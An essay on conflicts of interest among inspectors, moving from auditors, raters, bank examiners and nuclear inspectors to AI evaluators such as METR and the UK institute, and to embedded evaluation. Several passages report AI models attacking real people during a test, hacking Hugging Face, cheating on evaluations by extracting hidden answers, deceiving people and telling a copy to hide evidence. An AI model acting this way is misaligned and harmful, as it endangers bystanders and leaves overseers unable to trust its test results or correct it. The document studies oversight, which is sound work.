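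That argument implies that charging investors instead would not remove the bias, and some evidence supports this. In *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, Fazeli (2020) found that Egan-Jones, a rating agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds offering higher yields. Those upgrades would suit investors who must hold highly rated bonds but want higher returns. Changing who pays can therefore change the bias, depending on what the new payer wants from the result.

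After the financial crisis, Congress did little about issuers paying for their own credit ratings. Banker & Tradesman's *Panel Credit Raters Triggered Financial Crisis* reported that the Dodd-Frank Act left the basic conflict of interest in place, and that Senate investigators wanted the SEC to rank the agencies by the accuracy of their ratings. Such a ranking would have given the agencies more reason to be accurate, much as the bonus did for Gujarat's auditors.

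### Bias that auditors do not notice

The model assumes that the auditor knows the true answer and decides whether to report it. Psychologists who study accountants think this assumption is often wrong. Public companies in the United States must pay an outside accounting firm to audit their accounts. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, describe "moral seduction", in which professionals often don't realize how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. Accounting involves many judgement calls, so an auditor who wants to agree with a client can usually find a reason to.

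*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports experiments in which taking one side shifted both people's public statements and their private judgements, even when they had a clear incentive to be objective. The researchers concluded from the shift in private judgements that participants believed their own biased assessments.

If the bias is unconscious, neither penalties nor disclosure will remove all of it, since people cannot be deterred from something they do not know they are doing. An article by Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, summarised by Management And Accounting Web, argued that making auditors disclose their conflicts of interest might even increase the bias.

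The accounting profession has replied that auditors' training and professional standards let them stay objective enough. In 2006 the accounting researcher Mark Nelson argued for collecting more data before changing the system. In *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (2006), Bazerman, Moore and colleagues answered that doing nothing was riskier than reform.

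Nelson was right that experiments with short-term loyalties cannot show how large the effect is among experienced auditors with reputations to protect. The Gujarat results also show that auditors can become much more honest when their incentives change. But the false readings in Gujarat were often invented, and an auditor can choose to stop inventing readings. Unconscious bias is harder to change through incentives. Random assignment may reduce it more than penalties do, because it prevents the auditor from developing a stake in the client's success. Re-checks also help, because a second reading will reveal an error whether or not it was deliberate.

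### Sarbanes-Oxley and the inspection of auditors

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts for years. In 2000, it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for other services, so an unwelcome audit opinion would have put both sources of income at risk. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act reduced the value of keeping a client but did not remove it. Auditors may no longer sell services such as bookkeeping or the design of financial systems to the companies they audit. The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to another partner after five years. A committee of independent directors, instead of the company's managers, hires the auditor and sets the fee. But the firm can stay indefinitely, so the new partner still has a reason to keep the account. Three former SEC chairs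 had testified in favour of making companies change audit firms periodically, as Duflo and colleagues note, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to check the auditors. Its inspectors visit the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, choose some of their audits and review the working papers. Public companies must fund the board through a levy, but they cannot pick or dismiss its inspectors because the SEC appoints the board's members and approves its budget.

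Several studies suggest that these inspections improved audits. In 2016 the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those whose governments blocked inspections. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. The two groups had not differed in this way before inspections began. In 2017 Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that when inspectors had more criticism of auditors' work on clients' financial controls, those auditors became more willing to report inadequate controls.

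These studies compare existing firms and are not experiments, and countries that admitted American inspectors may differ in other ways from those that refused. PCAOB inspections also have limits that Gujarat's re-checks did not. Inspectors mostly review the auditor's paperwork instead of redoing the audit, so they may miss whatever the auditor never recorded. The board also keeps its criticisms of an audit firm's internal quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

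Re-checks deter bad auditing only if auditors cannot tell which work will be checked. In 2015 KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, began obtaining confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, with help from former PCAOB staff it had hired. Its employees then went back over the working papers for some of those audits. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle the SEC's case over this and cheating on internal training exams.

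### Drug companies pay but do not choose

Since 1992, drug companies in the United States have paid the FDA fees when they apply for approval of a new drug. The fees now cover most of the cost of these reviews. A company cannot choose its reviewers or take its application to another agency, and the FDA keeps the fee even if it rejects the drug. The law also sets a target for total fee income and spreads it across the industry, so approving one more drug brings the agency little or no extra money.

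In the model's terms, an FDA reviewer has no client to lose, at least while she stays at the agency. The industry's influence comes instead from negotiating with the FDA over what the fees will pay for, which happens before Congress renews the programme every five years. The companies have mainly obtained faster decisions. The FDA agrees to try to decide most applications within a set time, usually ten months for a standard drug and six for an urgent one.

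The evidence on deadlines is mixed. In 2012, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that FDA approvals bunched just before review deadlines. Drugs approved then more often had safety problems later, including severe warnings and withdrawal from the market. Records of the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines cut short the last stage of discussion. Some of the difference may arise because difficult cases take reviewers up to the deadline anyway.

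Faster reviews also help patients. In 2008 Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that quicker access to new drugs under the fee programme had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons at 56,000 years at most. Deadlines may therefore be justified even if they cause some mistakes. But the industry won them in negotiations about money, and a government that paid for reviews itself would have been freer to decide how much to value speed.

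### Who pays, who chooses and who checks the checker

| System | Who pays | Who chooses the inspector | Who checks the inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat before the reform | The plant | The plant | The regulator, rarely |
| Gujarat experiment | A central pool | A lottery | Engineering colleges |
| Bond ratings before 2008 | The issuer | The issuer | Almost nobody outside the agency |
| US company audits since 2002 | The company | The company's independent directors | The PCAOB |
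| US drug reviews | Drug companies, through fees | The FDA | Congress and outside advisers, now and then |

A company has much less influence over an inspector it pays for when it cannot withhold the money or give it to a different inspector. Levies on companies fund the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, whose inspections seem to have made auditors stricter. At the rating agency that Griffin and Tang studied, issuers paid for two teams, and the team that had to win the issuers' business was more generous.

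Letting a company choose its inspector is therefore probably more dangerous than having it pay the inspector, though no study has compared the two directly. Payment still matters when companies negotiate together, as drug companies do, because they can obtain terms that no single company could. Checking the inspectors' work helps under any arrangement, as long as the checks are unpredictable and someone acts on the findings.

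Random assignment also needs enough inspectors to choose from. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked in the first year of the experiment, and more wanted to join the new system than it could take. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. Proposals to pay AI evaluators from pooled funds, or to have insurers or licensing bodies oversee them, would have to work with far fewer qualified firms.

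## How much do AI evaluators depend on the companies they test?

An AI company that wants an outside check on an unreleased model can choose who does it, much as a factory in Gujarat could before the reforms. Unlike the factory, it usually doesn't pay a fee. Taxpayers fund the government institutes, and donors fund METR, the best-known non-profit evaluator. These testers depend on the company less for money than for access to the model and information about how the company trained and monitors it.

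### Who gets to see a new model

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and life-science work, to approved partners. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested earlier Anthropic models, but Anthropic did not give it this one. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that no developer had previously kept a major model from the institute before launch.

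Anthropic gave no public reason for not submitting Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute. Its announcement, quoted in Jones's *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026), described the model as "only available to a set of US organisations" and promised to work with the US government on adding foreign partners. Britain's Cabinet Office avoided criticising the company, replying that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Ticong noted in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026) that officials in Whitehall and at the institute were more worried in private.

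Anthropic's refusal to give the institute Mythos 5.1 looked suspicious because in July, during one of the institute's hacking tests, the earlier Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) reports that Anthropic had not linked its decision to that finding. But a company that wanted to punish a tester would probably not announce it, so Anthropic's silence is not evidence either way.

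Anthropic probably withheld Mythos 5.1 because the White House asked it to, not because of the July incident. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the British institute until US officials had tested them. An administration official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies", according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Either US officials had finished testing Astra by early September, or the policy was less consistent than the official claimed.

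In October the White House reversed its request, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had reportedly lobbied for the change. He said he was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models, but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026)).

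The institute therefore depends on the White House as well as on the companies, most of which are American. Pressure from a foreign government differs from industry capture, but it gives the institute a similar reason to avoid unwelcome findings. Some evidence suggests that the institute did not hold back. On 23 October, less than two weeks after Narayan's announcement, it published its investigation of the July incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues found that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. This is only one report, though, and outsiders cannot see findings that an institute decides not to publish.

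Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing mandatory. A British law could require companies to submit any model they sell in Britain. But if Washington told a company to withhold a model, the company would have to defy one of the two governments or leave the British market. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, called any British AI strategy that relies on the institute for more than two years "unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also needed months of talks to get Mythos 5 and did not get Mythos 5.1.

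On the day the British refusal made headlines, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to an organisation that had reviewed security incidents at OpenAI (Semafor, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, 2026). This was probably METR, which had investigated how OpenAI's agents came to hack the AI platform Hugging Face. Companies can therefore refuse one tester and admit another.

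### Testers inside departments that promote AI

The American tester, CAISI, belongs to a department that promotes industry, as Japan's old nuclear regulator, NISA, did. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the former US AI Safety Institute its present name and made it the industry's main contact in government for testing. He also told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. An office with that task has a reason to avoid findings that make American models look unsafe. In one of its first published evaluations under the new name, CAISI concluded that models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trailed American ones in performance and security. That may well have been true, but the department would also have welcomed the conclusion.

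The comparison also fails because Japanese utilities needed NISA's approval to run a reactor, whereas an AI company can release a model without CAISI's consent. A captured CAISI could still do harm if people wrongly assumed that a model was safe because the government had tested it and raised no objection.

The Commerce Department has also acted against the companies' interests. In summer 2026 the administration banned exports of Anthropic's earlier Mythos generation after the department warned that users might bypass its safeguards. The ban cut off foreign customers, which suggests that promoting industry is not the department's only concern.

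NISA's officials expected to move to other jobs in the ministry, while AI testers are more likely to come from AI companies and to be recruited by them.

The British institute is also part of a department that promotes AI, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In February 2025 the department removed the word "safety" from the institute's name and, on the same day, announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. The EU AI Office itself both enforces the AI Act and supports AI development in Europe. Of the three, it is formally the closest to NISA, because it has the power to restrict products. But its two duties conflict less than NISA's did, because most of the companies it supervises are American and the industry it promotes is European.

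### Reviews under a non-disclosure agreement

Testers who get access usually have to accept limits on what they publish. In 2025 METR reviewed OpenAI's safety experiments on gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and retrain. OpenAI had retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and wanted advice on whether these experiments were thorough enough.

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement that required it to submit its post to OpenAI for approval. OpenAI also accepted only recommendations about testing that it could carry out within 14 business days. An earlier version of OpenAI's guidelines had also allowed advice on safeguards. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model.

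OpenAI reported that it had adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations. METR lists 8 in its table, apparently because it considered one only partly addressed. That recommendation asked OpenAI to publish clear criteria for deciding when a model's capabilities are dangerous enough to count as "High" in its safety framework. OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks, but did not say what they were.

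Before publication, OpenAI asked METR to remove one passage, which compared an early draft of OpenAI's paper with the published version. OpenAI gave the ordinary reason that drafts are confidential. METR complied and said that its conclusions had not changed. But the removal took out evidence on the point where METR was most critical, which was OpenAI's response to the request for clear criteria. METR thought this was the one urgent recommendation that OpenAI had not fully met.

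A redaction right is a company's contractual power to remove information from an evaluator's published report. When METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it noted that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, but METR wrote that readers should not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". It also defended the arrangement, arguing that companies will share more technical detail if they can stop it from spreading.

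OpenAI had given METR unusual access, letting it use a version of the model without safeguards and read the model's private reasoning. METR's main measurement, the time horizon, still failed. A model's time horizon is the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person would need) that it completes half the time. Sol cheated on METR's tests more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. For example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left out those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures reliable.

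METR nevertheless concluded that Sol was not significantly more capable than other leading models, based on long-term trends and on test scores that OpenAI had given it. It also judged OpenAI's monitoring partly from incidents that OpenAI had chosen to share. METR acknowledged that this kind of testing cannot show whether a model is hiding its misbehaviour, because finding out requires deep access to the company's internal systems. This is one reason some evaluators now work inside the companies.

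Confidentiality also limits checks within METR. In February 2026 METR described six levels of secrecy for the information it holds. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they refer to unreleased models by codename. This protects companies' secrets, but it means fewer colleagues can spot a mistake or an overly generous judgement.

When a company redacts an evaluator's report, the evaluator can partly remedy this by telling readers whether the missing material matters. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that the report left out no redacted information important to its conclusions, except where noted. Readers still have to trust METR on this, but a company would find it hard to remove something important without METR having to disclose it.

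### Donations, free tokens and paid work

METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that it had never accepted payment from frontier AI companies for running evaluations. METR also refuses donations made by employees of those companies or at their direction, according to its donation page.

METR can afford this policy because it has received large philanthropic donations. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a group of donors, and its *Updates* reports that it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. With that much money, METR would not need to please any one company to stay open.

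However, the companies do give METR free tokens, the units of text by which they meter use of their models. METR uses them for evaluations, research and engineering. With $71 million, METR could buy tokens for released models, but it cannot buy access to unreleased ones. This gives the companies some influence, because they can stop supplying tokens whenever they like. Adan and colleagues therefore treat a philanthropic grant as a resource the evaluator controls, but credits from a provider as only partly under its control.

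Other evaluators have closer commercial ties. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built a mathematics test called FrontierMath with money from OpenAI. Epoch disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI used the test to advertise its new model, o3. Its contract had prevented an earlier announcement. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, though nobody has shown that it trained on them. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role, and Epoch later admitted that it should have been more open.

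Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic, raised $80 million in 2025 in a funding round co-led by Sequoia Capital, which also owned shares in OpenAI. An investor like Sequoia may benefit when a model sells well, regardless of its test results.

Donors can have stakes in AI companies too. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists grants of more than $34 million since March 2025 from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna. This is a weaker tie than a fee, since Coefficient Giving has long funded work on the dangers of AI and its grants do not depend on how Anthropic's models score. But banning donations from company employees removes only part of the conflict of interest if an evaluator still accepts them from company shareholders.

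### People who move between testers and companies

Frontier AI research is a small field, so testers and developers often know each other. The British institute recruited Geoffrey Irving, later its chief scientist, from Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, later its chief technology officer, from OpenAI. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, moved the other way, joining Anthropic in 2025.

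METR has similar ties. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had finished. He is a former OpenAI researcher, and METR began as a project inside the research centre he founded. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports on companies. Disclosure helps readers, but the research on auditors suggests that it does not remove a bias the evaluator has not noticed.

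High salaries at AI companies make it harder for evaluators to hire. In 2025 the British institute advertised technical posts at about £65,000 to £145,000 a year, which is high for a civil servant but often less than the companies pay. Barnes says METR also competes with the companies for staff, because judging the companies' safety arguments requires people who understand the latest research.

The rules on what testers may do after they leave vary.

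| Employer | Limits on later jobs |
|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Officials may need approval for an outside job for up to two years, and the government can impose a delay or conditions |
| CAISI | Officials may join a company, but may never represent it to the government on specific matters they worked on. Senior officials may not lobby their old agency for a year |
| EU AI Office | Staff must declare new jobs for two years, and the Commission can forbid those that conflict with its interests |
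| METR and other private evaluators | No equivalent legal rule |

These rules mostly cover former officials who use their contacts to influence their old employer. But the patent study found favouritism while examiners were still deciding cases, before they changed jobs. American law bars officials from working on matters that affect a company with which they are negotiating a job, but it does not cover officials who merely hope to be hired later. There are so few testers that a similar study of them would struggle to detect anything but a very large effect.

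### Do evaluators think like the companies?

Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. Critics have also singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Many effective altruists worry that AI could cause a global catastrophe, and some helped build both the evaluators and the companies.

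The biases alleged in these complaints would run in opposite directions. Friends of the companies might understate risks, while people who fear a catastrophe might overstate them. The White House's complaint also supports its own policy that the industry should find ways to police itself. Even so, evaluators and companies that share a background may both worry about certain dangers and overlook others.

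The clearest sign that evaluators share a company's outlook is their use of its standards. In its review of Sol, METR judged whether the model had reached the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had also defined the thresholds for gpt-oss. METR had reason to use OpenAI's standard, because governments have not set their own thresholds and a company is more likely to act on a warning expressed in its own terms. But an evaluator who accepts the company's definition of danger will miss any danger that the definition leaves out.

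Evaluators have also influenced the companies. In September 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, published an argument for responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. Anthropic published a policy of this kind the same month, and other companies followed. METR therefore helped to shape the standards it now applies. Because it promoted these policies, it may find it harder to see their faults.

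METR's reading of Sol's misbehaviour also shows why shared assumptions matter. OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which the model deceived people or instructed another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR found this somewhat reassuring, reasoning that if OpenAI could detect these problems, it would probably detect worse ones, such as a systematic effort to gain power. The argument is reasonable, and METR added that it would worry more if future models seemed better behaved. But it is also the interpretation OpenAI would prefer, and someone less familiar with the company might have seen the same incidents mainly as a reason for delay.

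People from other fields see different gaps. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the defence contractor Booz Allen, complained to Curi that many evaluations measure only performance, and often ignore how frequently a model creates security flaws in software or how much its answers vary with the wording of a request. Booz Allen evaluates AI for its own clients, so Syphard has a commercial reason to find fault. But evaluators with similar backgrounds can miss the same problems, so it still helps to include some like Booz Allen, even if they know less about frontier models than METR does.

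### METR's criticism of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic suggest that access and friendship have not made it reluctant to criticise the companies that let it in. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

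Anthropic then planned changes to its report, and METR revised its review to account for them. In May, METR published both versions of the review with a list of the differences. This is a useful safeguard because readers can see whether METR softened its review after talking to the company.

METR was critical again on 20 October, when it reviewed the section on misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Misalignment is when a model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from this was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also told readers that examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version made it think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

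This is good evidence that METR can reach conclusions a company dislikes. It is weaker evidence of independence, which also requires someone to enforce those conclusions. Gujarat's auditors reported to a regulator that could close a plant, but METR cannot delay a release, and Anthropic can ignore its criticism or decide not to invite it back. In a 2024 post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR called for evaluators to have formal arrangements and guaranteed access. Its caveat about Sol two years later shows that it still lacked them in its work with OpenAI.

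METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion mainly because current models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of the company's safeguards or training. That reason will weaken as models improve, and METR was not confident that its methods would detect when the risk was no longer low.

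## Can evaluators who work inside an AI company stay independent?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access" to the company. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess models during and after training. Amodei wrote that the idea had a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes station supervisors among a bank's staff. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time.

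No bank can revoke its examiners' authority. Some examiners became deferential anyway, so the precedent is also a warning.

### Examiners who worked inside banks

Before the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York kept teams of examiners in the offices of the largest banks it supervised. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, why the examiners had missed the dangers. Beim interviewed about two dozen people, most of them at the New York Fed. He described staff who deferred to the banks, avoided contradicting their superiors and softened findings to reach consensus. Some thought they needed friendly relations with bankers to get information. One person told him they saw capture set in within three weeks on the job.

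Beim did not compare examiners inside banks with examiners who worked elsewhere, so his report cannot show that working inside a bank made examiners deferential. Cautious superiors would have made staff at the Fed's headquarters about as deferential.

The New York Fed then hired more specialists. One of them, the lawyer Carmen Segarra, joined its team at Goldman Sachs in late 2011 and concluded that Goldman had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Segarra says her superiors pressed her to change the finding. The New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012 and said it bases such decisions only on performance. She sued, but the court threw the case out before trial.

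Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, which ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* reported on in 2014. In one, her boss called a Goldman deal with the Spanish bank Santander "legal but shady", but the reporters found his team timid when it questioned Goldman about it. The recordings are unusually good evidence of how examiners talk, because nobody had yet accused them of anything. But they come from one team, and some of Segarra's colleagues disagreed with her about Goldman's policy.

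In 2014 another federal bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, announced that it would rotate its examiners more systematically and move some of them out of the largest banks' offices. Federal law already barred senior examiners from working for a bank for a year after leaving their agency if they had examined that bank for two or more of their last twelve months there. The Federal Reserve extended this cooling-off period to more of its examiners in 2016.

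Rotating examiners weakens personal ties, but a new examiner must rely on the bank to explain its business. McCarty's model suggests that this dependence also favours the firm. Moving examiners off site has a similar drawback, because they overhear less and meet fewer junior employees.

### Inspectors stationed at nuclear plants

American nuclear regulators face the same trade-off. After Three Mile Island, the NRC stationed resident inspectors at every plant, and it normally limits each inspector to seven years at one plant. The plant owner's staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is on the way. The NRC's long-standing rules also require the owner to give inspectors free office space and immediate access "equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", and AI companies have recently promised something very similar.

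Inspectors with good access can still miss a problem. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. The resident inspectors had missed it. NRC staff had worried about this kind of leak the previous autumn and drafted an order to close the plant for an inspection by the end of the year, but the agency let it run until February. The NRC's inspector general found that the agency had done so largely to spare the owner expense.

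### What an invited evaluator lacks

Bank examiners and resident inspectors have authority because the law gives them a right of access that the company cannot revoke, and because they work for an agency that can fine the company or stop its activities. American law also protects nuclear workers from retaliation for taking safety concerns to the NRC. When these inspectors failed, the fault often lay with their agency, which had the power to act but did not use it.

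An evaluator invited in by a company may see as much as a resident inspector, but she has none of these protections. Her main power is to publish. Bank examiners have almost no power to publish, since American law keeps their ratings of individual banks secret, but they can ask their agency to order a bank to fix a problem. If a company redacts an embedded evaluator's findings, the evaluator has no such agency to turn to. Redaction rights therefore matter more for METR than they would for a bank examiner.

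### The pledges and the Accord

Amodei's pledge came after the public learned how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" on 12 September, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Elon Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also called for embedded evaluators that month.

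Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the technical case for placing evaluators inside AI companies. Outside testers usually received a model's final version shortly before its release. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model might do its worst damage while only company staff are using it, for example by interfering with its successor's training. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an outsider cannot examine by testing the model.

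The White House Accord on Super Intelligence commits companies to less than Amodei or Altman promised. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that promise by commissioning an ordinary outside test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that OpenAI presented its programme in November as fulfilling the Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

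### The minimum conditions that evaluators asked for

On 18 September, before either company had announced its terms, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which lists five conditions.

The signatories' first condition was independence. No frontier AI company should own or govern an embedded evaluator, do other significant business with it or make any payment depend on its findings, and the evaluator should keep full editorial control. Second, they wanted each company to embed several organisations with different expertise and let them say publicly where they disagreed. The third condition was transparency about methods, findings, access and terms. Companies could remove material only temporarily, and only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.

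The fourth condition was that evaluators be protected against retaliation, including lawsuits, and have funding that would continue even if their conclusions were unwelcome. Finally, evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

Some signatories run organisations that companies might embed, such as the non-profit research lab Transluce, and would gain from generous terms. Others, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, have no obvious interest of this kind. The conditions are similar to those a resident inspector has by law, except that they don't include the power to stop anything.

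Twelve days later, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings carry no weight in the company's decisions. It suggested building each evaluation around the developer's own safety claims, which the evaluator would try to verify or disprove. The paper drew many of its principles from independent auditing in other high-stakes industries and focused on the risk that AI models covertly work against their developers.

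Testing specific claims makes it harder for a company to rely on vague assurances, since the evaluator can say that a particular claim failed. But the claims have to cover the right dangers, and if the developer chooses the claims, it also decides which dangers go unexamined.

### What each company agreed to

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. It gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026) and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk-assessment team (春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require redactions.

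The loss of the veto was a real change. Five days later, METR published its review of Anthropic's claims about misalignment under older terms, which allowed Anthropic to block publication or redact any part. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic did neither. Even an unused veto can influence a report, because the writers know the company has it.

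OpenAI's programme, which it set out on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, divides the work among four groups:

- Apollo Research is testing whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for its results.
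- Transluce is judging how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training.

| Test | METR at Anthropic | The four groups at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Under Amodei's pledge, safety practices, incidents, models and training | A separate subject for each group, within limits agreed with OpenAI |
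| Access | Nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk-assessment team | Selected models, data and staff; OpenAI decides on Transluce's requests for more |
| Length | "Ongoing", under Amodei's pledge | Apollo four months, Transluce six weeks |
| Payment | No fee for METR's first assessment, but free tokens | No fee for Transluce, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Redaction right | Anthropic can remove non-public information but cannot veto conclusions | OpenAI can ask Apollo and Transluce to remove confidential information; Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
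| Conflicts of interest | Evaluators should hold no equity in Anthropic; METR discloses conflicts it cannot remove | OpenAI's protocols cover conflict disclosures; OpenAI also screens Transluce's staff for conflicts |
| Cooling-off period | No legal rule binds METR's staff | OpenAI's protocols cover cooling-off periods |
| Power to end it | Anthropic can withdraw access | The pilots expire, and a longer arrangement needs OpenAI's consent |

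Anthropic offers broader and longer access, while OpenAI has spread the work across more groups, as the Forum recommended. Both companies can still end these arrangements. A resident inspector has access for as long as the plant has a licence, but Transluce will be negotiating its second assessment, which it hopes to start in early 2027, while writing up its first.

Some evaluators have closer ties to the company than others. Anthropic also uses Accenture, a consulting firm that announced a large partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 and agreed to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude. That seems to conflict with the Forum's rule against other significant business. Goodfire's work at OpenAI is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so Mowshowitz thinks it looks like contract work. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion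 and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it still has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI if it might one day sell to them.

### Why critics called OpenAI's terms narrow

Transluce was the first to criticize its own arrangement. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Its staff will use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' private reasoning. They will also see selected tests and records of earlier training. But Transluce may publish results only about released models. Apollo argued that the most serious risks may appear before release, and Transluce can tell OpenAI, but not the public, what it finds about those risks.

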